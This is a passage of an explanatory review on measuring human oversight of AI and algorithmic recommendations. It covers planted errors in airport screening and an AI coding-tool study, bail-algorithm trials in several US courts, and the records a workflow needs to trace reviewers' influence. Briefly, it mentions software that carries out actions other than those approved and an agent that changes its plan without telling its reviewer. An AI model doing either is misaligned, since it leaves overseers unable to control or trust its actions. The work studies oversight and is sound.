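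Since the exercises were identical, the label can't have changed how visible the mistake was. It most likely changed the teachers' criterion, though it may also have affected how closely they read. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to a belief that a harsh AI grader is competent. This explanation is tentative because the teachers rated the grader only after grading the exercise. On average, they also rated the AI as less able than the colleague, even when it was harsh.

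The effect seemed larger among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who were confident with technology, but the estimates for the different groups overlap too much to be sure. The survey took about seven minutes and no student received the grades. A teacher with 30 real exams to check and no list of correct answers might miss more mistakes, or might take the job more seriously.

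### Fake threats at airport checkpoints

Airports have planted errors in live work for years, using a technique called threat image projection. Schwaninger and Wales's *One year later* traces the idea, which predates its use at checkpoints, to the psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. The United Kingdom regulates the technique's use for cabin baggage, and QinetiQ, the contractor that produced *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, has supported the programme for more than 20 years.

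While an airport security screener looks at the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, the software occasionally adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife. If she presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was fake. If it was, she examines the bag again without the added picture. The system records each hit and miss. Screeners in the European Union whose hit rate is too low must take further training, and some airports reward or penalize screeners based on their hit rate.

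These studies are valuable because airports can check planted errors against covert tests, a more realistic method in which somebody tries to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint. The results can't show how often people defer to an AI system, because the screener searches each image without a recommendation.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) compared how well screeners at a European airport detected planted images with how well they detected real items in covert tests. The data included four years of records, covering about 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners, along with 1,184 covert tests. Screeners who caught more of the planted images also caught more of the real items. Starting from the average detection rate of 79 percent for real items, a planted-image score one standard deviation higher corresponds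 to a rate of about 85 percent. However, screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so the score can help to rank screeners but overstates how many real items they would find.

### Realism

The planted images may have been easier to spot partly because they looked unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images from a European airport. The screeners judged 34 percent of them unrealistic. In some, a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Others were technically sound but showed an item in an implausible place, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Such problems appeared in 65 percent of the images of loose items in a tray and 8 percent of the images of bags.

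These flaws seem to have had a fairly small effect on the scores. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports a later experiment in which 83 other screeners searched the same images. Threats that lay at an odd angle to the other items were easier to find, but the researchers estimate that removing this flaw would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7 to 12.8 percent. Threats that seemed to pass through other objects were no easier to find than the rest.

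A realistic AI mistake is harder to create than a realistic picture of a gun, because an AI system usually gives reasons. If the benefits agency simply changes "grant" to "refuse", the reasons will contradict the recommendation, and an officer can spot the planted error without looking at the evidence. If the agency asks the system to argue for the wrong decision, the argument may be more persuasive than the system's ordinary mistakes. The agency could also reuse real mistakes from previous years, but only those that somebody found, which are probably easier to find than the rest.

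### Rarity and long sessions

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, found that changing how often threats appeared shifted screeners' criterion for reporting a threat. Real bombs almost never appear, so airports regularly show screeners fake ones to keep them ready to flag a bag. At the airport with four years of records, the software added a fake threat to 2.9 percent of bags.

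A planted error is therefore a treatment as well as a measurement. Suppose the benefits agency starts planting errors and the officer's catch rate rises from 50 to 62 percent because she objects more readily. The 62 percent is accurate while the planting continues. If the agency plants errors for one month a year and reports that month's catch rate, it will overstate her rate for the other 11 months.

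The agency could avoid this by planting errors as rarely as the system makes them, but it would wait a long time for a result. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong and the officer reviews 100 a month, planting 20 errors at that rate would take almost 17 years. At the other extreme, half of all recommendations in the heart-sound trial were wrong, so its catch rates may not carry over to a system that fails once a month.

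Airport studies also give context for the Claude Code testers' decline. In a four-month study at a working airport, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023, *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*) let 22 screeners work for up to an hour at a time instead of the usual 20 minutes. Their hit rate fell over the session when the flow of bags was heavy but stayed stable when it was light or average. An earlier study by Meuter and Lacherez found a similar pattern. When screeners examined more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94 percent to 92 percent after 20 minutes and to 87 percent after 30.

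These declines are far smaller than the testers' fall from 17 to 5 percent. Screeners have training, regular tests with planted items and immediate feedback, any of which might explain the difference. Searching a bag is also a very different task from reading a command. The airport results at least suggest that a long session doesn't have to ruin a reviewer's attention if the work arrives slowly enough.

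### Reviewers who learn to spot plants

The average hit rate on planted images rose over the four years that Buser and colleagues studied. The screeners may have become better at finding threats, or they may have learned to recognize the pictures. Each of the airport's two image libraries held about 1,000 pictures and showed every item from four angles, so the two together held at most about 500 different items at a time. The airport replaced at least 10 percent of the pictures each year. An average screener saw 345 planted images every six months, and so would have seen each item more than once a year on average.

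The screeners may also have become more willing to object. The researchers could not check this because the system recorded only the total number of rejected bags, which included many rejected for ordinary reasons such as large bottles of liquid.

Office workers may also recognise a planted error because the invented claimant has no earlier correspondence, or because a colleague mentions having seen the same strange case last week. The agency can look for this by comparing how often officers catch new plants with how often they catch plants that have been in use for months. If they catch 80 percent of the old plants and 50 percent of equally difficult new ones, the 50 percent is the better estimate of how often they catch real mistakes.

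Recognising planted errors can also make reviewers more likely to miss real ones. A screener who has only seen fake threats may assume that a bag is harmless once the system tells her that the suspicious object is not a planted image. An officer might approve a strange refusal because she thinks it is another test and expects somebody to remove it afterwards.

### Deception and errors that escape

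Planted errors require some deception, but an organisation can tell reviewers that plants exist without telling them which cases they are. Airport screeners know the system monitors them this way. The participants in the heart-sound trial consented, but the researchers did not tell them beforehand that the system would fail and explained this only afterwards. A medical ethics board had approved the plan.

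Telling reviewers that errors have been planted probably changes how they behave. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 93 percent of people warned that the AI could make mistakes later said they had noticed some, compared with 82 percent of those not warned. These figures are self-reports, and the warned group may not have corrected more mistakes. Still, a catch rate from an announced programme applies to reviewers who expect planted errors. This is a problem if an agency wants to know how officers behaved before the programme began, but much less of one if it intends to keep the programme running.

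The more serious danger is that a planted error takes effect. The Claude Code study changed only the text on the screen, so approving the dangerous command could not run it. The heart-sound trial used old recordings and put no patient at risk. In their four-month study at a working airport, Buser and colleagues had every bag with a fake threat screened again. The national aviation authorities allowed the study only on condition that it stop at once if security suffered.

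The benefits agency would need a similar barrier between the officer's signature and the letter to the claimant. If the claimants are invented, nobody loses money when she misses a planted error. Real claimants could lose money if the barrier ever failed, and their payments might arrive late even if it worked. The agency would also have to keep the planted errors out of the system's training data, because the system could otherwise learn from each one she missed that she approves of such refusals.

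Planted errors can harm real claimants even if none takes effect. An officer who expects them may object more readily to every recommendation, including correct ones to pay. In the earlier example, the officer who objected more readily stopped 18 more correct recommendations in every thousand, and some of those could be payments that people were waiting for.

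## Field trials and natural experiments with judges and managers

Field studies examine working judges and managers who decide about real people, so researchers don't have to wonder whether participants would have been more careful if the decisions mattered. But real decisions rarely have a known right answer, as planted errors do, and researchers must find their comparisons in how a court or firm handles its cases.

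### The Dane County bail trial

From mid-2017 until the end of 2019, Dane County in Wisconsin showed judges a risk recommendation in about half of its bail hearings and withheld it in the rest. The recommendation was based on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which turns a person's age and criminal history into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest, plus a flag for violence. A local formula uses these to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond (a signed promise to return to court), but the judge may ignore the recommendation.

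*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that a clerk numbered the county's cases in order of arrival, and the judge received a printout of the recommendation only if the last digit was even. Staff also worked out recommendations for the odd-numbered cases but did not show them to the judge. The trial therefore shows how often the judge's decisions matched recommendations the judge had not seen.

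Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from this trial. In 943 of them the judge did not see the recommendation:

| Judge's decision | Tool recommended signature bond | Tool recommended cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Cash bail | 89 | 149 |

In the other 948 the judge did see it:

| Judge's decision | Tool recommended signature bond | Tool recommended cash bail |
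|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 543 | 162 |
| Cash bail | 70 | 173 |

The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5 percent of cases (716 of 948) when the judge saw the printout, and in 69.9 percent when the recommendation was hidden. Showing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Without the hidden cases for comparison, a county might wrongly conclude that the tool determined the outcome of most of its bail cases.

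Chance accounts for much of the remaining agreement. The judge gave signature bonds in about three-quarters of cases and the tool recommended them in nearly two-thirds, so random decisions at those rates would agree about 57 percent of the time. Another 13 percentage points of agreement probably arise because the judge and the tool used some of the same facts, such as a long criminal record.

If seeing a recommendation never pushed the judge away from it, the printout changed roughly 5 or 6 percent of decisions. Without that assumption, the two tables are consistent with any share up to about half. A share that high would require the judge to have reversed nearly every decision in the cases where the tool recommended cash bail, which is hard to believe.

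The printout moved the judge's decisions in both directions. When the tool recommended a signature bond, the judge required cash bail in 14.9 percent of cases without the printout and 11.4 percent with it. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge required it in 43.3 percent of cases without the printout and 51.6 percent with it. The judge gave 705 signature bonds in each group, so comparing only the overall bail rates would have shown almost no effect.

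The judge overrode 24.5 percent of the recommendations they saw, and 162 of those 232 overrides spared the defendant cash bail. Compared with accepting every recommendation automatically, the judge's overrides changed about four times as many decisions as were changed by showing the judge the recommendations.

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that these figures describe one decision-maker. The figures also measure the effect of the whole printout, which listed the criminal history behind the scores. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer could see the printout too, according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the trial's final report, so some of the effect may have come from the lawyers' arguments.

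The unaided baseline also has a weakness, because a judge who sees the tool's advice in every second case may learn its rules and apply them to the others. The trial would then understate the tool's influence. Ben-Michael and colleagues assumed that this did not happen and used only first arrests to make the assumption safer, which excludes repeat arrests. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) reports that 968 of the 4,445 arrestees in a larger Dane County dataset had at least two cases.

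The final report, which covers all 30 months, also found a modest shift towards the recommendations. The shift was larger for some defendants. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, which signals high risk, 45 percent received signature bonds when the printout was available, compared with 58 percent when it was not.

### Scoring a judge who never saw the advice

Researchers can use the hidden recommendations to check Douer and Meyer's entropy ratio, H(D|A)/H(D), which is supposed to equal 1 when the recommendation does not influence the decision.

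| | Recommendation withheld | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of all decisions, H(D) | 0.815 | 0.821 |
| Entropy where the tool recommended a signature bond | 0.606 | 0.512 |
| Entropy where the tool recommended cash bail | 0.987 | 0.999 |
| Weighted average of those two, H(D\|A) | 0.745 | 0.684 |
| Responsibility, H(D\|A)/H(D) | 0.91 | 0.83 |

When the recommendation was hidden, the judge made every decision without it, yet the judge's score is only 0.91. This is because two independent judgments about the same person tend to correlate, and the formula counts that correlation against the judge. A county that showed the recommendation in every case would calculate 0.83 and might attribute the entire 0.17 shortfall from 1 to the tool, even though about half of it (0.09) is present when the recommendation is hidden.

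In the cash bail row, entropy rises slightly even though the judge followed these recommendations more often once they were visible. It rises because the judge went from requiring cash bail 43 percent of the time to 52 percent, which is closer to an even split.

### Comparing accuracy when outcomes are missing

It is harder to establish whether the tool improved the judge's decisions, because court records show only what happened under the bail decision the judge made. This is known as the selective labels problem. Suppose a signature bond counts as a mistake if the person is arrested again, and cash bail counts as a mistake if the person would not have been arrested again on a signature bond. Researchers can identify the first kind of mistake from court records, but not the second.

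Randomisation avoids part of this problem. The last digit of a case number has nothing to do with the defendant, so apart from chance, the two groups contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Each of these people gets either a signature bond or unnecessary cash bail, and the court sees the good behaviour only of those who get the bond. If their share is one percentage point higher in one group, the share given unnecessary cash bail must be one point lower. Researchers can therefore calculate the difference in unnecessary bail between the groups without knowing its level in either.

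The counts that Imai and colleagues published allow a rough version of the calculation for new arrests. Of the 705 people who received signature bonds without the printout, 211 were arrested again and 494 were not. With the printout, the numbers were 202 and 503. As a share of all cases:

- mistaken signature bonds fell from 22.4 to 21.3 percent;
- signature bonds that went well rose from 52.4 to 53.1 percent, so unnecessary cash bail fell by 0.7 points.

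Overall, mistakes fell by about 1.7 points, but the standard error of that difference is nearly 4 points. The same calculation gives a rise of 0.8 points for missed court dates and 2 points for violent crime, and chance could easily explain all three differences. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for differences between the cases and also found no significant improvement.

Comparing the judge with the tool acting alone requires more guesswork. In 89 of the cases without a printout, the judge required cash bail where the tool recommended a signature bond, and the tool's recommendation could have been right or wrong in each. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate the difference between judge and tool under the most and least favourable possibilities, using the cases with a printout to narrow the range.

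Even so, following the tool alone would clearly have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did, with or without the printout. For violent crime, the tool's overall error rate was also significantly higher. The researchers varied how bad an unnecessary bail was relative to a mistaken signature bond, up to 100 times in either direction, and the data never favoured the tool. They could show that the judge was better only if one unnecessary bail counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as one mistaken signature bond when the outcome was a missed court date, or at least 0.35 times as bad when it was violent crime. Llama 3, an open language model given the same inputs, was also harsher and less accurate than the judge.

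On this measure, the judge's overrides did better than auto-accept, but they may have had little effect on crime. Danser and colleagues report new arrests in 28 percent of cases with the tool and 27 percent without it, and found no significant change in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. They suspect that the tool separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly and that bail rarely deterred anyone. They estimate that only about 5 percent of arrested people would behave differently depending on the bail decision. The judge overrode the tool in a quarter of cases, so if that estimate also holds for those cases, the judge changed the later conduct of only about one defendant in 80. The overrides could still matter a great deal to people who avoided jail or kept their money.

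### The same tool in Utah

If bail rarely changes behaviour, what counts as a correct decision is also less clear. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) sort defendants by what they would do under each decision. Some would avoid arrest either way, and some would be arrested again either way. Cash bail prevents a new arrest in a third group and causes one in a fourth. The usual measure of accuracy counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would offend without it, including people who would also offend after paying it, so a judge could score well by imposing bail that prevents no offences.

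They apply this framework to another randomised trial of the PSA, which covered 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. The judges decided from paper files, without a hearing, and were much harsher than the tool. In more than half of the cases where they did not see the tool's recommendation, they required cash bail although the tool would have recommended release without it.

Judges in Utah agreed with the tool's recommendation about 42 percent of the time when it was hidden from them and about 48 percent of the time when they could see it. Showing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by about 6 points, almost the same as in Dane County, Wisconsin, although the agreement rates in the two places differ by more than 27 points. Comparing the two courts by agreement rate alone would wrongly suggest that the tool had far more influence in Wisconsin.

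Most of the disagreements in Utah were in the same direction, so the changes did not cancel out. Releases without cash bail rose from about 18 to 24 percent of cases, but the entropy ratio fell only from 0.995 to 0.98.

### Sixty-two judges and one algorithm

Few courts will randomise what a judge sees, but many assign cases to judges by rota. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used a rota in a large mid-Atlantic city to test whether judges' overrides improved on the algorithm's recommendations. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 18 percent of all recommendations, with rates of 12 percent for recommendations to release and 54 percent for recommendations to detain.

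Comparing the judges' raw results would confuse skill with strictness. A judge who releases only the safest-looking half of defendants will see little misconduct among them, even if the judge is poor at telling the harder cases apart. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved at that judge's own release rate.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 13 of those released miss court or are arrested again. At the same release rate, the algorithm would release the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores. If 11 of those 80 would have missed court or been arrested again, the judge's choices led to two extra incidents without releasing more people.

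The 11 is hard to find because the judge detained some of the people the algorithm would have released. The rota helps because it determines who hears cases that arrive at similar times, so each judge gets a similar mix of defendants. If a lenient colleague releases nearly everyone with a score below the algorithm's cut-off, the misconduct rate among those released is a good estimate for everyone below the cut-off, including the people the stricter judge detained.

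Where no judge had a release rate of 100 percent, Angelova and colleagues plotted the misconduct rate of each judge's defendants against the judge's release rate, drew a line through the points, and extended it to 100 percent. They repeated this for each cut-off. When they ignored the rota and instead assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant, they could conclude only that between 0 and 98 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

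Using the rota, they estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it (with a standard error of about 6 points), while the other 10 percent did better. On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 69 percent of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release, though this estimate is less precise.

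The difference between good and bad judges seems to be more than luck. A judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise. But the better judges did not override more or less often than the others, so an organisation could not have identified them by counting overrides.

The better judges seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. This fits the research that *Man and machine* (2026) reviews, in which judges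 often give too much weight to striking information.

The method relies on the assumption that judges are trying only to limit misconduct. The law in this city allows them to consider only that risk, and results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes. But a judge who released a single parent out of compassion would still look unskilled by this method.

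The comparison also differs from the auto-accept baseline because it replaces the algorithm's cut-off with the judge's own release rate. A judge who ranked defendants exactly as the algorithm does but detained twice as many would score zero, as if the overrides had made no difference, even though they sent many more people to jail. The 90 percent figure therefore measures the quality of the judges' choices, not how much influence they had.

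The algorithm did influence the judges. Their release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detention. But the risk score printed on the report rose from 5 to 6 at the same threshold, so the judges may have been reacting to the score, the recommendation or both.

### A recommendation without new information

A Kentucky law that took effect in June 2011 unintentionally separated recommendations from risk predictions. Bail judges there could already hear over the phone whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. The law added a recommendation to release all low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and left the risk calculation unchanged.

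Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used about 131,000 cases to measure how the recommendation affected decisions. One comparison subtracts the change in decisions for high-risk defendants from the change for low- and moderate-risk defendants over the same period. A narrower one compares defendants on either side of the boundary between moderate risk (13 points on the risk scale) and high risk (14 points). The label differed across this boundary both before and after the law, but the recommendation differed only afterwards. Subtracting the earlier gap in decisions from the later one therefore removes the effect of the label.

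Lenient decisions rose by about 50 percent for low- and moderate-risk defendants overall, and by about 40 percent near the boundary where the recommendation changes. The recommendation may not explain the whole increase, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had ignored. Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not, and estimated that judges had already used the risk level in about 80 percent of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright found that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent near the boundary where it changes. This increase is relative, so if judges had previously released 20 of 100 such defendants without money bail, they would now release 26 to 28.

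The recommendation told judges nothing new about the defendant, so why did it change their decisions? Albright suggests that it changed who would take the blame. In the model, a judge sets money bail when

chance of detention × cost of detaining someone < chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct.

The left side is the judge's expected loss from setting money bail, and the right side is the expected loss from not setting it. Suppose half of the people who get money bail can't pay and stay in jail, and the judge counts each detention as a loss of 1. The defendant has a 10 percent chance of misconduct, for which the judge would suffer blame of 8. The left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.8, so the judge sets money bail. If the judge can say that the legislature recommended release, the blame might fall to 4. The right side would then be 0.4, and the judge would release the defendant, even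 though neither the defendant nor the judge's opinion of the defendant has changed.

Some public episodes suggest that judges and prosecutors face such pressure. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after his office asked for low bail, at odds with the risk assessment, for a man who went on to kill. But the data can't rule out other explanations. Judges may have taken the recommendation as what the legislature wanted, or disliked having to give a reason for departing from it. The reason could be as short as "flight risk", so an override took almost no time.

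If people defer to avoid blame, some of their deference has little to do with trust in the system. A benefits officer might think the system is wrong to recommend refusing a claim and still sign the refusal, because nobody will criticise her for following the recommendation. Better evidence about the claim would not change her decision, but a promise of support from her manager might.

The case also shows that whoever sets the cut-off can have a lot of influence over decisions. About 90 percent of Kentucky's cases fell into the low and moderate groups, but judges had previously made lenient decisions in only 32 percent. Albright calculates that to match existing practice, the recommendation would have had to apply to scores below 4 instead of below 14. The legislature's choice of cut-off changed many of the judges' decisions, even though their formal authority stayed the same.

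Such effects may not last. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises Stevenson and Doleac's study of risk scores in felony sentencing in Virginia. Higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but judges were lenient towards young defendants with high scores and used the scores less over time. A trial that ended after the first few months could have overstated the tool's lasting influence.

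### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Employers, like courts, face missing outcomes, because a firm never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied managers who could overrule job test results. According to a summary by Angelova and colleagues, managers who overruled the test more often ended up with worse hires. This suggests that overruling the test made hiring worse on average, although managers with few good applicants might both overrule it more often and hire weaker people.

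The bail studies give employers little reason to treat a high override rate as a warning sign in every setting. Override rates did not predict skill among the 62 judges, and the Dane County judge, who overrode almost a quarter of recommendations, did better than the tool. People may also depart from guidelines because they know more. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less closely than other patients did.

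### Why the judge won in one court and lost in another

The Dane County judge did better than the tool, while most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than theirs. This may be partly because a tool that predicts poorly is easier to improve on. The city's algorithm was built for local defendants and updated several times, and its scores predicted misconduct about as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model did. The PSA uses the same scoring everywhere in the United States, and in Dane County people with high scores for missing court were only slightly more likely to miss it than people with low scores.

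The courts also differed in what judges could learn about a defendant. In Dane County, defence lawyers sometimes told the judge about a defendant's job, family and ties to the area, none of which the PSA considers. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city usually decided from a written report before the hearing began. Hearings there generally lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link, and prosecutors almost never attended. These judges had some information that the algorithm lacked, but less opportunity to ask about it than judges in Dane County.

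The two studies also use different tests, and a judge could pass one and fail the other. Suppose that 20 of 100 defendants would get into trouble if released. A tool ranks all 100 perfectly by risk, but its cautious designers made it recommend bail for the top 40, including 20 who don't need it. A judge requires bail from only 20 people, eight of them unnecessarily, and misses eight who would get into trouble. Following the tool's recommendations would produce 20 mistakes, compared with the judge's 16, but using its ranking to require bail at the judge's rate, from only the 20 riskiest people, would produce none.

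Ben-Michael and colleagues ran the first kind of test, and Angelova and colleagues ran the second. The difference probably matters, because the PSA recommended cash bail in 36 percent of the Dane County cases and the judge required it in about 25 percent. Much of the tool's poor performance could come from the county's cut-offs, which the county could change without changing the scores. An agency deciding whether to let recommendations take effect automatically would want the first test, since it would be adopting the cut-offs too. The second is more useful for finding out whether the agency's reviewers have any information that the system lacks.

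Finally, the Dane County judge may have been unusually good. About one judge in ten in the mid-Atlantic city beat the algorithm, and a study of any one of them would have found that human judgment was superior. Comparing the Dane County tool with judges at their own release rates would help settle this, but the method needs many judges who hear similar cases, and the published accuracy analysis covers only one judge.

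## What a workflow has to log

Researchers could compare the Dane County judge with the tool because staff stored every recommendation, including those the judge never saw. Many organisations store only a name and a time, such as "refusal approved, J. Ortiz, 10:06". An agency can use such a log to count approvals and measure the time between them. An officer who approved 40 refusals in two minutes can't have read the files, but if she approved them over a day, the agency can learn almost nothing from the log about her influence. The log doesn't include the recommendations, so the agency can't calculate even an override rate, and it contains no evidence of what she would have decided alone.

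Recording that an override happened helps only a little. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a forum hosted by the European Commission, Phiri (2026) describes a clinician who overrides a high-confidence AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital can probably show that the override happened, but not what the clinician saw or which version of the model was running. Royce Priem replied that some of these facts exist only at the moment of decision. Unless software records what was on the screen and whether there was still time to intervene, nobody can reconstruct these details afterwards.

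### One refusal, field by field

The record below, for an invented claim decided on 12 March, has enough detail to study the officer's influence.

| Field | Entry for this claim | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| System version and settings | Version 3.2, which recommends refusal at a score of 70 or more | The influence of whoever chose the settings |
| Recommendation | Refuse; score 74; "undeclared savings account" | Override rate, together with the final decision |
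| Options not shown | Ask the claimant for more documents | Control of the options |
| Judgment before the recommendation | Grant, 9:58 | Reliance and deference |
| Recommendation first shown | 9:59 | Whether her judgment and her reading came before the advice |
| Evidence opened | Claim form, 9:51; bank statement, 10:01 | Whether she could have found a mistake |
| Edits | Corrected the appeal deadline in the letter | Changes that leave the recommendation standing |
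| Final decision | Refuse, 10:06 | Override rate; effect of the advice |
| Reason | "Undeclared savings" | Whether she used anything beyond the recommendation |
| Action carried out | Letter sent and payments stopped, 10:20 | Whether her decision took effect |
| Later reversal | Appeal panel granted the claim in November, because the account was the claimant's mother's | Whether the AI or the officer improved the outcome |

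This claim does not count as an override, because the officer's final decision matched the recommendation. But she meant to grant the claim until she saw the recommendation, so she seems to have deferred to it, and the appeal suggests that her first judgment was right. She also influenced the case by correcting the letter. Without that correction, the claimant would have received the wrong deadline and might have missed the appeal.

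The manager who lowered the system's cut-off for recommending refusal may have had more effect on this refusal than the officer who signed it. Until 2 March, the system recommended refusal only at a score of 80 or more. Under that setting it would have recommended granting this claim, which is what the officer meant to do. The system also ranked a request for documents second, but the screen showed only the top option. A request might have revealed whose account it was.

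The officer entered her first judgment before opening the bank statement. If she knew advice was coming, she may have guessed quickly and left the real work for later, so the entry isn't quite an unaided baseline. The agency can check this by withholding the recommendation altogether in some randomly chosen claims. If officers refuse 30 percent of those claims but only 15 percent in their first judgments on the rest, the first judgments are a poor guide to what they would do alone. The agency should mark these claims, and any that contain a planted error, in a part of the record the officer can't see.

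A reviewer may open a document without reading it, so a missing entry in the log of opened documents is more informative than a present one. If she never opened a bank statement and had no paper copy, she can't have caught a mistake that only the statement would reveal.

Organisations often ask for a reason only when a reviewer overrides the system, as Kentucky did with its bail judges, so agreeing takes less work. Asking for a reason either way removes that difference and lets the agency compare reasons for agreeing with reasons for overriding. But a written reason is weak evidence of independent thought, since most of the 50 analysts repeated the agent's arguments as their own. This officer's reason also repeats the system's. A reason that mentioned something in the file but not in the recommendation would be better evidence that she had read the file.

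The agency should log the action separately from the decision, because the software may do something other than what she approved, as it did with the suspension letters in Yang's experiment. It should also log the time of each. If the system had stopped the payments at 9:40, before she opened the file, she would have been approving something that had already happened.

Reversals come mostly from appeals, and recipients don't appeal payments they shouldn't have received. An agency that relied on this field alone would learn about some wrongful refusals but almost no wrongful payments. Auditing a random sample of both refusals and grants would correct this.

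### When one field is missing

Suppose another officer doesn't have to enter a first judgment, and the log doesn't record when the recommendation first appeared on her screen. She opens a file at 2:00, opens the bank statement at 2:03 and signs the refusal at 2:12. The log would be the same whether she read everything, made up her mind and then looked at the recommendation at 2:11, or saw the word "refuse" at 2:00 and spent 12 minutes looking for grounds.

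If the log showed that she viewed the recommendation at 2:11, the agency could conclude that it did not guide her reading. A log showing that she viewed it at 2:00 would not prove that she deferred to it, because she might have refused the claim anyway.

The same gap can invalidate a measure even when officers enter a first judgment. Suppose an officer working alone would disagree with the system on 20 of 100 claims, and would switch to its recommendation on 12 of those 20 after seeing it. If she enters her own judgment first, as the agency intends, the log contains 20 disagreements and 12 switches, a reliance of 60 percent. If she looks at the recommendation first, she enters the system's answer on those 12 claims, and the log contains 8 disagreements and no switches, a reliance of zero. The agency can't distinguish her from an officer who never switches. If the log also recorded when she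 viewed each recommendation, the agency could discard every first judgment entered after that.

### Who set the cut-offs, defaults and permissions

A case record can include a version number that points to a separate log of system changes, since the record can't hold that history itself. For each change, the log needs the old and new settings, the date, who asked for it, who approved it and why. It should cover cut-offs, defaults (e.g. whether the screen opens with "approve" already selected) and permissions (e.g. who may look at the cases that the system filtered out).

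Suppose the agency reruns a month's claims with the old cut-off of 80 and finds that the new cut-off added 60 recommended refusals, 57 of which the officer signed. To work out how many of those 57 claimants would have been paid under the old cut-off, the agency needs to know what she would have done with a recommendation to grant. Her first judgments give a rough estimate, and a trial that randomly assigned claims to the two cut-offs would give a better one.

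The change log can also record reviewers' influence on the system, if each entry lists the files that prompted the change, such as the missed-appointment refusals that one officer kept sending back. The agency should also log requests that the developers turned down, so it can tell how often officers asked for a change and didn't get one.

### One approval for many actions

An AI agent may take hundreds of actions after a single approval. Suppose the officer approves an agent's plan to clear a backlog of claims with missing documents. The agent sends 180 reminders, closes 30 claims and suspends two payments. The approval log has one entry for all 212 actions. If the agent asked her again before each closure and she rejected three of the 30, her override rate would be 10 percent for closures but only 1.4 percent across all 212 proposed actions.

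Agents usually leave plenty of records. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists user messages, the model's responses and reasoning, calls to tools, what the tools returned, times, and error codes. None of this shows whether the officer looked at the list of 30 claims before she approved the plan. The workflow also has to store the plan as she saw it, what she opened, and the permissions she gave. Each later action needs a reference to the approval that allowed it. If the agent changed its plan halfway through, the log should show which actions came after the change and whether anyone told her about it.

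*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI in software security, calls a permission of this kind an action envelope. A named person decides in advance which actions the system may take and within what limits, and the organisation should be able to undo those actions in time. Anything outside the envelope waits for approval or doesn't happen. Whenever someone widens an envelope, Ghanem wants the organisation to record the change and who made it.

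That record matters because an envelope moves influence from the person who reviews actions to the person who sets the limits. If the officer chooses "don't ask again" for closures, no more of them reach her, so her override rate on later closures can't be measured. Her one decision affects every later closure, and after making it she has at most standby control. If her manager chose the setting, the manager had that influence instead.

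### What timing reveals

Detailed records take a lot of work to keep, so it would help if simple timing data could show how much a person contributed. Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, tested this on existing logs from 1,447 sessions in which people wrote stories and essays with suggestions from GPT-3, an older language model, and on 219 programming traces with snapshots every 15 to 45 seconds. No public data set included people who had pasted in a whole AI text and lightly edited it, so Davalos and Zhang simulated this behaviour, which they call wholesale delegation.

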